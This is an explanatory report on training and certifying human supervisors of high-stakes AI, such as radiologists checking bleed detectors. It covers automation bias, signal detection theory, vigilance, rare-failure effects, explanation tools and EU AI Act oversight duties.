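# Training and certifying the human supervisors of high-stakes AI, and whether explanation tools help them spot failures

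## The supervisor's job, the kinds of failure and the kinds of explanation tool

Human oversight of AI means assigning a person to watch an AI system, notice when it fails and step in. Governments and companies rely on it where a wrong output could injure someone or deprive them of a job, a benefit or their liberty, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems it classes as high-risk. The supervisor may be a radiologist, a hiring manager, an air traffic controller, or an engineer who never reviews individual cases. All of them need to tell failures from sound outputs. Organisations hope to improve this ability with training, certificates and tools that explain a model's output. But any of these could make supervisors more suspicious or more trusting of the system without making them better at spotting errors.

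### What a supervisor does

Between July and September 2021, a Danish hospital sent head CT scans from its emergency department to RAPID ICH, a commercial program for detecting bleeding inside the skull. When the program detected a possible bleed, it returned the relevant images marked "suspected hemorrhage"; otherwise it returned nothing. For *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026), two senior neuroradiologists read all 844 usable scans without seeing the program's marks and found bleeding in 63. The program had flagged 55 of these and missed 8, nearly all of them small bleeds. It had also flagged 203 scans that showed no bleeding, so about four in five flags were false. Thickening of the membrane around the brain probably explains 71 of the false alarms, and harmless calcium deposits another 58. A first-year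 resident who read the same scans found 60 of the 63 bleeds and raised 72 false alarms. The hospital was running version 1.0, and the US clearance documents for version 3.0 report much better figures.

The supervisor of another product may face a different mix of errors. *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model* (Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues, 2025) examined a bleed detector's output on 48,208 head scans, using a language model to extract the correct answers from radiologists' reports. The detector caught 81.5% of the 3,136 bleeds and raised a false alarm on 2.6% of the scans without one. A radiologist working with it would find most flags genuine and have more reason to worry about the roughly 580 bleeds it missed.

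Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe the supervisor's work as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. The radiologist monitors by comparing the flag, or its absence, with the scan, the patient's history and the program's known weaknesses. The radiologist then assesses how likely the output is to be wrong and what would happen to the patient if it were, and decides whether to accept the output, override it or ask for a second opinion. The intervention might be a corrected report, an urgent call to a neurosurgeon or a warning to the people who maintain the program. Whatever the radiologist does changes the situation, and the loop starts again.

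In the same framework, supervision is a deliberate activity that someone has to assign, and it succeeds if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims. The least demanding is for a person to take over when the system stops working or reaches its limits. The next is to detect errors and override them. The most demanding is for person and machine together to do better than either alone, which requires the supervisor to leave correct outputs in place as well as fix wrong ones. In the Danish data, for example, a supervisor who overrode every flag would remove all 203 false alarms but would also dismiss 55 real bleeds.

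The radiologist is a front-line supervisor who judges individual outputs as they appear. Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight usually needs at least two more layers of supervisors, who look at different evidence and need different knowledge.

| | Front-line | System-level | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who, in radiology | The radiologist writing the report | Senior radiologists, clinical safety teams, system designers | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies |
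| What they watch | One scan and the AI's output on it | Alert rates, clusters of overrides and incident reports over weeks or months | Audit findings, adverse event reports, signs of use beyond the approved purpose |
| What they can do | Override the output, seek a second opinion, escalate | Retrain the model, restrict it to some patients, suspend it | Order retraining, restrict or withdraw approval |
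| What they must know | How to read head scans; the tool's limits and typical failures | How to run audits and investigate incidents; how the model behaves across many cases | Regulation, contracts, safety evaluation |

One person can hold several of these roles. A radiologist who uses the program to make a diagnosis is also supervising it. Combining roles can cause trouble. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. The two duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

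Sterz and colleagues also give the most exact account of when oversight works. They define a supervisor as effective if and only if four conditions hold. The first is causal power, meaning the supervisor can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A supervisor whose stop button is broken lacks this power. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would achieve. The third is self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. A person watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles may lose it when nothing happens for hours, because attention wanders. The fourth is fitting intentions, meaning the supervisor wants to reduce the risk. An employee who has to justify every override in writing may prefer to let a doubtful output stand.

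The first three conditions are also the usual conditions for moral responsibility. On this account, supervisors who lacked the power or knowledge to prevent a harm were not responsible for it, whatever their job description. The definition is less helpful for examining supervisors. It requires "sufficient" knowledge, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much that is because it varies with the setting.

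Explanation tools mainly affect epistemic access, while training could in principle improve all four conditions, for instance by teaching people to notice when their attention slips. Both face a problem that Sterz and colleagues take from earlier critics: organisations often adopt AI to outdo human experts, then ask the same experts to catch its mistakes. In the Danish hospital, even a junior doctor read the scans better than the program did, but supervisors of a stronger system cannot count on that advantage.

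### Ways a system can fail

The simplest failure is a single wrong output, such as a small bleed that the program left unmarked. The radiologist has the same scan and, with enough skill and time, can see the mistake directly.

Some failures are caused by the conditions in which the system is operating. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot crashed fatally after failing to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection authority, attributes the failure to lighting and obstacles that were rare in the system's training data. The briefing warns against assuming that a system will hand over control in such conditions, because many cannot recognise them. The supervisor therefore has to know the system's limits beforehand.

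Drift is a slower process, in which a model becomes less accurate as patients, equipment or procedures come to differ from those in its training data. If a hospital changed its scanning protocol and false alarms gradually became more frequent over several months, no individual scan would look unusual. Gaube and colleagues list shifts in alert rates and clusters of overrides among the signs of drift. Only a system-level supervisor who reviews many cases together can see these signs.

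A model can also be right for the wrong reason. Suppose most of the bleeds in a training set came from one trauma centre, whose scanner printed a small label in the corner of each image. The model might learn to respond to the label instead of the blood, which researchers call a shortcut. This is hard to catch by checking outputs, because the outputs are correct until the model processes scans from somewhere else.

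Unfair treatment of a group may be equally hard to see in individual cases. In 2020 Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used an algorithm to set school grades partly from each school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students suffered disproportionately. A teacher looking at one lowered grade could not have known whether it was part of a pattern. Another problem, according to the EDPS, was that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

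Language models can also fail by fluently fabricating information. A model that drafts a radiology report might describe a comparison with an earlier scan that does not exist, in the same assured prose as the rest of the report. To catch this, the radiologist has to check the patient's file for the earlier scan. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, argues that doctors easily overlook such fabrications because they tend to defer to automated advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent language conveys more confidence than the content deserves, though it found no study that had tested this directly.

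### Automation bias

Supervisors can also fail, typically through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The output becomes, in the standard phrase, a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This can lead to a commission error, which is acting on a wrong output, as when a radiologist reports a bleed because the program flagged a calcium deposit as one. It can also lead to an omission error, which is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when the radiologist misses a bleed on an unmarked scan.

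Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested whether faulty software alerts lead people to miss dangers and to act on false warnings. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe drugs for nine fictional patients, each with one dangerous prescription on their list. The students missed 49% of the dangerous prescriptions without alerts and 8% with accurate alerts. When the software gave no alert for the dangerous drug and warned against a safe one, they missed 78%. They also withheld the safe drug in 64% of these cases, compared with 7% when there were no alerts. They made these errors even though the researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and had built a drug reference into the system. The participants were students and the alerts were far simpler than modern AI, but the experiment shows that people can make more errors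 with faulty advice than with none.

Experience partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

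*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* separates a weak form of automation bias, in which users do not consult contrary evidence that is readily available, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. An explanation tool gives the supervisor more evidence, which might well help someone who had not looked, but it is less obvious why it would help someone who already knew of contrary evidence and deferred regardless.

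Failures that trigger no alert are especially hard to catch. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, proposes that clinicians tend to treat the absence of an alert as evidence of safety, and do so more as they come to trust the system. In the Danish data, this assumption would usually have been right, since 578 of the 586 unmarked scans were clear. It would have been wrong for the other eight, which are the cases the hospital needs a supervisor to catch. Telling staff to trust the program less might help them catch some of these, but it would also lead them to reject more of its correct outputs. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, distinguishes being more willing to intervene from being better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones.

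### Explanation tools

Feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. One simple method covers a patch of the image, reruns the model, records how far the bleed score falls, and repeats this across the whole scan. Other methods calculate how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the score. The result usually appears as a heatmap, or saliency map, laid over the scan. A radiologist could use it to see whether the model responded to the suspicious area or to something irrelevant, and an engineer could look through hundreds of heatmaps for signs of a shortcut. Some products draw a box around a suspected bleed, which looks similar but is part of the model's answer and doesn't explain it.

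Tools that show similar examples retrieve past cases that the model represents much like the current one. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, and the tool finds the stored images whose numbers are closest. A radiologist might see five earlier scans with their confirmed diagnoses and judge whether the resemblance is medically meaningful. The supervisor needs expertise in the subject but very little knowledge of AI.

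A counterfactual tool searches for the smallest change to an input that would have changed the model's output. Gaube and colleagues describe software that scores recorded job interviews, where poor audio can lower an applicant's rating. A counterfactual could show the hiring manager that the same answers with clearer sound would have passed. Auditors could use the method to test whether changing only the accent alters the score.

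A confidence score is the model's estimate of how likely an output is to be correct. It doesn't give reasons, but supervisors use it as they use explanations, to decide which outputs to check more closely. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the outputs marked 90% confident are correct. Sterz and colleagues describe a variant in which the model produces a set of answers that has a guaranteed probability of containing the right one. The system acts alone if the set contains one answer, and a person chooses if it contains several. If a commercial product provides no measure of confidence, a hospital can add a separate monitor. *Automated real-time assessment of intracranial hemorrhage detection AI* (2025) proposes one for bleed detectors, modelled on a panel of doctors reviewing the same case.

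A written rationale is an explanation in ordinary language, which may include the reasoning text that a language model produces before its answer. The EDPS recommends that automated decision systems give a clear rationale so that operators can judge whether the logic is sound. Anyone who knows the subject can read a rationale, either on the front line or in a later audit. But a model can fabricate a rationale, as it can any other output, and the rationale it writes may not describe the computation that produced the decision.

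Mechanistic interpretability tries to describe that computation. Researchers record the activity inside a model, look for patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, and then alter those patterns to see whether the output changes as expected. In the earlier example, they might find a pattern that tracks the scanner's label, suppress it and see the bleed score drop sharply. The work requires access to the model's internals and considerable technical skill, so it mainly suits engineers and auditors. A radiologist with a patient waiting could use the findings only after someone had turned them into a simple warning.

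### Training duties, certification and licences

Rules differ on whether anyone must confirm that a supervisor is competent. The lightest requirement is a training duty, which requires an organisation to train its supervisors but not to examine or certify them. Article 26 of the EU AI Act is an example. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, explains that the article requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

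Under employer certification, a rule requires the employer to state in a formal document that a named person is competent for a task. An inspector can ask for this document, and the employer must answer for it. However, the employer still judges the person's competence, and it needs the post filled.

A public authority issues a licence or permit, and the named person may not do the work without it. Pilots, air traffic controllers and doctors all hold licences. A medical licence covers the practice of medicine, so it allows a radiologist to read a head scan with or without an AI flag, but it does not by itself show that the radiologist knows how the flagging program tends to fail.

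A voluntary credential is a certificate that a private body issues and no law requires, such as a professional association's certificate in AI auditing. Employers can ignore it, but it may be more demanding than a compulsory licence that an authority grants for passing a written exam on rules, because a private course can make candidates find real errors in a real system's output.

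## Theory: what a supervisor must know to tell a failure from a sound output

Certifying a supervisor's competence requires first working out what it consists of, and signal detection theory offers a way to do this. Psychologists use the theory to study how people decide whether a faint signal is present in noisy evidence. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people looking for inaccurate or unfair outputs. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring in the same terms, with supervisors gathering cues that something may be wrong until they have enough evidence to step in.

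### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

The signal here is a failure of the AI system. A supervisor scores a hit by challenging a wrong output and a miss by accepting it. Challenging a sound output is a false alarm, and accepting one is a correct rejection. Commission and omission errors both count as misses because both let a wrong output stand.

Imagine that every output gives the supervisor some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Wrong outputs give more on average, but the two groups overlap, because some mistakes look plausible and some correct answers look odd. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the point on the same scale beyond which the supervisor intervenes. Researchers estimate both from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

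d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means the supervisor challenges sound outputs as often as wrong ones. A higher c means the supervisor demands more evidence before stepping in. The formulas make the simplifying assumption that the two bell curves have equal width.

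Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. A supervisor with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 catches 16 of the failures and wrongly challenges 98 of the 980 sound outputs. Only 16 of the 114 challenges, about 14%, are right, even though the supervisor's sensitivity (d′) is a fairly high 2.1 (0.84 + 1.28). If a manager asks for half as many false alarms and the supervisor complies only by demanding more evidence before challenging an output, d′ stays the same and the hit rate falls to about 0.68. Catching more than about 68% of failures at the halved false-alarm rate would require a higher d′.

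| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Failures caught, of 20 | Sound outputs challenged, of 980 | Challenges that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Stricter criterion | 0.68 | 0.05 | 2.1 | 0.6 | about 14 | 49 | 22% |
| Higher sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 18 | 49 | 27% |

### When overriding makes things worse

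The first supervisor's usefulness depends on what happens after a challenge. If a colleague takes a second look, catching 16 errors may justify 98 needless checks. But if the supervisor overrides the output, the result can be worse than no supervision. In a yes-or-no task such as bleed detection, overriding a correct answer always produces a wrong one, so the system's 20 errors would become 102, made up of the four the supervisor missed and 98 new ones.

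With 16 hits and 98 false alarms, overriding still does more good than harm if an uncorrected failure is more than six times as harmful as a mistaken override. For the stricter supervisor, the threshold is between three and four times. Compared with the stricter criterion, the laxer one catches about two more failures per 1,000 outputs but adds 49 false alarms, so it is better only if a failure is more than about 21 times as harmful as a mistaken override, as a missed brain bleed might well be.

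If missing a failure and overriding a sound output are equally bad, the best criterion for a supervisor with a d′ of 2.1 is so strict that they would catch about four of the 20 failures and wrongly override two sound outputs. An inspector who counted only the missed failures might think this supervisor negligent, but intervening more often would increase the total number of errors.

### What the supervisor has to know

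Supervisors need to know the task itself, since they have to judge what a correct output would look like. But being good at the task is not quite the same as being good at catching the system's failures. A radiologist who tends to overlook the same small bleeds as the program will not catch those errors. Another radiologist with the same overall accuracy, but who makes different errors, will supervise that program better.

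For the same reason, it helps a supervisor to know the system's limits and typical errors. A radiologist at the Danish hospital could check each flag for thickened membranes and calcium deposits, the program's two most likely sources of false alarms, and look especially for small bleeds on unmarked scans.

The supervisor must also know which cues separate failures from sound outputs. Gaube and colleagues mention outputs that break a rule of the profession, valid confidence estimates and signs that a case differs from the training data. They say a supervisor can use such a cue only if it is available and the supervisor notices it and interprets it correctly. An explanation tool might meet only the first of these conditions. A cue is also informative only if it is more common among failures than among sound outputs. If a heatmap looks just as strange when the model is right as when it is wrong,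 learning to read heatmaps will not raise d′.

Two further kinds of knowledge help the supervisor set the criterion. The first is the expected failure rate. If only two of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, the supervisor in the worked example would still raise about 100 false alarms, and fewer than 2% of the challenges would be right. The rate can also differ sharply between types of output from the same product. At the Danish hospital, most flags were false but very few unmarked scans contained a bleed, so a radiologist there should need little evidence to doubt a flag and, if all mistakes were equally harmful, much more to doubt an unmarked scan.

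Different mistakes rarely do equal harm, so the supervisor also has to know what each would do to the patient, applicant or passenger. Gaube and colleagues note that the downsides people see in errors and interventions influence how they read the evidence. These may include burdens on the supervisor, such as the paperwork for each override, which encourage a strict criterion for overriding for reasons unrelated to the patient.

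Finally, a hit prevents harm only if the supervisor knows how to intervene and how long each intervention takes. A remote vehicle assistant with good sensitivity may correctly see a collision coming, but can't prevent it without knowing which command stops the car.

### Domain expert or specialist in AI failures

Scholars of oversight differ on who should have the knowledge to tell a failure from a sound output. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) gives doctors and judges as examples of supervisors who can evaluate an output because they know the field. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative, the oversight expert, who is trained to detect AI failures.

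One argument for using domain experts as supervisors is that the evidence of a failure is often in the individual case. A specialist in AI failures who cannot read a head scan will not see a small unmarked bleed, however well they understand the model. But other failures, such as drift and shortcuts, may leave no trace in a single case, and few radiologists have learned to look for them, so there is also an argument for using the specialist.

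Domain experts themselves seem to want some of the specialist's knowledge. Faas and colleagues ran workshops with four groups of three psychologists and computer scientists, who had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 exam or exercise answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They were happier with approaches that used what they knew about the AI's strengths and weaknesses, such as looking for points it tended to award wrongly. The workshops were small and recorded what participants felt worked, so they are weak evidence about how many errors each approach catches.

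The dispute is partly about different jobs. Front-line supervisors can hardly work without domain expertise, though they also need to know how the system tends to fail. System-level supervisors need technical expertise and access to someone who can tell them whether an odd pattern matters. Gaube and colleagues tried out their template for planning oversight in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that completing it properly required people with domain, technical and governance expertise.

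### Fading attention

A supervisor with all this knowledge can still miss a failure because their attention has drifted. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts how Norman Mackworth began in 1943 to study why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar. In his best-known experiments, people watched a clock-like hand for occasional double steps, and they detected fewer of them after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, it typically sets in within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of the decline in the first 15. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, which concerns air traffic controllers, cites a study in which detection fell by 15% in 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

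Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace 75 years of debate over whether tired observers become less sensitive or merely more reluctant to respond. The largest body of evidence for a loss of sensitivity is a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, which covered 138 experimental conditions and found an average effect size of 0.71. Thomson and colleagues later objected that people in these experiments raise very few false alarms. When the false-alarm rate is already near zero, it cannot fall much further, so greater reluctance to respond lowers mainly the hit rate, which looks like a loss of sensitivity.

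To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch for words naming four-legged creatures. For one group, they added lures, the names of creatures without four legs, to produce more false alarms. When they compared responses to the real targets with responses to the lures, the criterion still became stricter over time, but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. Klein and Feltmate accept that some reported losses are artefacts of this kind but think it is unwarranted to dismiss them all. A third possibility is that people stop looking for a while. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, regard the decline as one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology and its explanation as still open.

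The practical findings matter more than the theory for designing a supervisor's job. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so a course that only told supervisors to stay alert would probably do little. Donald Broadbent, another early researcher, concluded that signals that remain in view do not produce the decline. This suggests that the problem is more serious for someone watching live video from a fleet of vehicles than for a radiologist, whose scan stays on the screen until they have finished.

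### Rare failures

Radiologists are more exposed to a different problem, the tendency to miss rare things more often than common ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing targets fell from 50% to 1%. Supervisors of a good AI system are in a similar position, because better systems fail less often.

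Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect on specialists at work. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a large hospital. Even with these additions, only about 1% of cases were cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12% of the cancers. In that session, all six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but the difference was not statistically significant.

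These rates imply that the radiologists used a stricter criterion in the clinic (c of about 0.2) than in the laboratory (−0.3). They also imply a somewhat lower d′ in the clinic (1.4 against 1.8), but with only 50 cases of each kind, the difference in d′ could easily be chance. The settings also differed in that the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient was waiting.

A much larger body of experiments suggests that rare targets mainly affect the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, observers' criteria became stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), a very large effect. The difference in sensitivity was 0.13, and its confidence interval included zero. Professionals were no less prone to the shift than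 novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower, but the direction was very consistent.

Caruso and colleagues also found that telling people after every trial whether they were right made the shift larger. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that nothing was there, and observers learn to expect nothing. This is a problem for trainers because feedback also teaches people to recognise failures, and in Mackworth's experiments it helped to sustain attention. A supervisor who gets accurate feedback on a reliable system may become better at recognising its failures but less willing to report them.

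Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a rival explanation, that people miss rare targets mainly because their attention drifts. They had 60 people search for a T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of the displays, and asked after a quarter of the trials whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. The participants were members of the public searching simple shapes online, with no feedback, so the result may not carry over to professionals. If it does, telling supervisors to be more suspicious will help less than giving them work that holds their attention.

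As the worked example showed, a stricter criterion is the right response to rare failures when both kinds of error are equally harmful. The danger is that people seem to adopt one when failures are rare whether or not the relative harms justify it.

### The ironies of automation

A deeper difficulty, raised by Bainbridge (1983) in *Ironies of Automation*, is that automation can remove the skills people need to supervise it. The paper concerns process plants, with some examples from aircraft, but researchers on AI oversight still cite it. Bainbridge observed that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks they could not work out how to automate.

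One of these tasks is taking over when something goes wrong. An experienced plant operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, whereas a novice makes it swing around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the automatic controls may have become a novice again. Knowledge also becomes harder to retrieve when people rarely use it, and they learn it properly only by acting on it and seeing the result. Yet the operator has to take over when conditions are abnormal and the job demands more skill than usual.

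Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. In manually controlled plants, they sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. Someone who must suddenly take over doesn't have that time and has to act on very little information.

The other task left to the operator is monitoring. Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work to argue that people cannot watch for unlikely events for more than about half an hour, so an alarm has to do it, but someone still has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automatic controls may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

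Operators have to check a system that does the job better than they do. Bainbridge called this task impossible when the computer weighs more factors than a person can follow, because operators can then only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, and may have no sound basis for doing so.

Bainbridge's point may be too strong for many AI systems. In the worked example, the system got 20 of 1,000 outputs wrong. The supervisor misjudged 102 but still caught 16 of the system's 20 errors. A less accurate person can be a useful supervisor if their errors fall on different cases from the machine's and challenging an output leads to an easy second check. Bainbridge's point holds where the supervisor has no independent evidence, or where the machine's few remaining errors are on the cases that people also find hardest.

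Bainbridge's worry about skill applies more directly to AI. The plants of 1983 relied on people who had learned the work by hand, and Bainbridge doubted that later generations would have their skills. Radiologists who trained before AI are much like those workers. Researchers have already reported a loss of skill among endoscopists who worked with AI.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations should teach general problem-solving strategies rather than set responses to particular faults. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response. Bainbridge held that the plant should not be built if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable. The most reliable systems may need the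 greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. The usual commercial reasoning is the opposite, that a better system justifies spending less on the people who watch it.

### Green's argument against relying on supervisors

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, turned such doubts into an argument about law. Green examined 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms, including 23 enacted or proposed laws. The argument has five steps:

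1. Many policies permit governments to use algorithms in high-stakes decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
2. This condition protects the public only if the person can do what the policies expect, such as correcting mistaken or biased predictions.
3. The great majority of research on people working with algorithms suggests that they cannot do this reliably.
4. The condition therefore fails to give the protection it promises.
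5. Because it appears to give protection, it makes faulty algorithms easier to adopt and lets vendors and agencies push the blame onto front-line staff.

Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate, with evidence that any proposed form of human oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved this justification. Green does not conclude that governments should ban algorithms altogether or let them decide without human oversight.

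Green defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output, so the argument applies to front-line supervisors and leaves open whether auditors and engineers who study many cases do better. For front-line supervisors, the third step is the easiest to dispute. Sterz and colleagues point to cases in which operators did catch a system's errors. The EDPS accepts that a human presence may be merely symbolic, but holds that oversight can improve outcomes if the person can monitor the system substantively. On this view, past failures reflect badly designed jobs, poorly chosen people or inadequate training, all of which an organisation can improve.

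The evidence for this reply is mixed. Better design clearly helps with fading attention, as the effect of breaks shows, but it has done less to help people detect rare failures. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including working in pairs and forcing people to respond more slowly. Only short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback increased the detection of rare targets. These bursts also increased false alarms, which suggests that they worked at least partly by relaxing people's criterion for reporting a target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting extra test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

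Selecting supervisors for this skill might help, because some people are consistently better than others at finding rare targets, but an employer would need to show that a laboratory search test predicts performance on the job. Sterz and colleagues describe the benefits of training in earlier research as inconsistent, and the trials need closer examination.

These replies weaken Green's third step as a general claim about what people can do. They offer much less support for the policies Green criticises, which usually assume, without asking for evidence, that supervisors will be effective. If supervisors' effectiveness depends on good design, selection and training, an organisation should show that its own arrangements work, which is close to what Green proposes.

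### Telling a gain in sensitivity from a shift in criterion

An explanation tool or a training course can change a supervisor's sensitivity, their criterion or both. Suppose that after a course the stricter supervisor in the worked example catches 80% of failures instead of 68%. If the false-alarm rate stays at 5%, d′ has risen from 2.1 to 2.5 and the supervisor has become better at recognising failures. If the false-alarm rate has doubled to 10%, d′ is unchanged and the supervisor has only become more suspicious. Readers of a study that reported only the share of failures caught could not tell which of these had happened.

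A change in criterion can still be useful. If radiologists accept almost all of a program's outputs and a missed bleed is very harmful, making them more suspicious could save lives. But the shift would also bring more false alarms, and a manager could achieve it without buying an explanation tool, by telling radiologists to query more outputs.

To separate the two, a study has to include both sound and wrong outputs, establish independently which are which, and report both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. It should compare people with and without the tool or course on similar cases. If supervisors also rate their confidence in each judgement, researchers can see how hits and false alarms would change together under stricter or laxer criteria.

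The study also needs enough false alarms to measure. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that a stricter criterion and a loss of sensitivity cannot be told apart when the false-alarm rate starts at or near zero. Suppose a supervisor challenges none of 50 sound outputs in either of two sessions, while the hit rate falls from 70% to 50%. A rate of zero has no finite z value, so researchers such as Caruso and colleagues count it as half a false alarm, which here gives a rate of 1%. The calculated d′ then falls from about 2.9 to 2.3, though the supervisor may only have become more reluctant to intervene. Including some sound outputs that look suspicious, much as Thomson and colleagues did with their lures, makes it easier to tell a change in criterion from a change in sensitivity.

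The proportion of wrong outputs also matters. Researchers often make half the outputs wrong, because a realistic failure rate would require thousands of cases. Caruso and colleagues' findings suggest that d′ measured this way may carry over reasonably well to a workplace where failures are rare, at least while people pay attention. The hit rate probably will not carry over, because the same supervisor is likely to use a stricter criterion at work and miss more failures.

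## What general AI laws require of supervisors

General AI laws apply to many kinds of system, so they cannot describe in detail what each supervisor must know. The EU AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. For a bleed detector, the provider would usually be a software company and the deployer a hospital.

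### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 governs how providers design high-risk systems. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people assigned to oversee it to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including for anomalies and unexpected performance;
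- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
- (e) interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Points (a) and (c) concern what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and could improve a supervisor's sensitivity. Points (d) and (e) concern causal power. Point (b) may help less than its prominence suggests, because awareness of automation bias could shift a supervisor's criterion without improving sensitivity. Awareness did not stop the students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment from following wrong alerts.

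None of the five points covers the underlying task, such as reading a head scan or judging a job applicant. Article 14 also does not require anyone to show that a particular supervisor can do the five things. If a provider supplied a clear manual listing the program's typical false alarms, it would probably have met its duty even if the hospital assigned a radiologist who never opened the manual.

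The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The AI Act defines about 70 terms, but it does not define competence, training, authority or support. Deployers remain free to organise their own staff and resources when they carry out the oversight measures that the provider has specified.

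Article 26 also gives deployers some system-level duties. They must monitor how the system operates, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A hospital could compare these logs with its radiologists' reports and later diagnoses to estimate how many of the program's failures its radiologists catch, but the Act does not require this. The Act also uses the same four words for front-line and system-level supervisors, although their jobs differ.

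### The two-person check

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a camera feed with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

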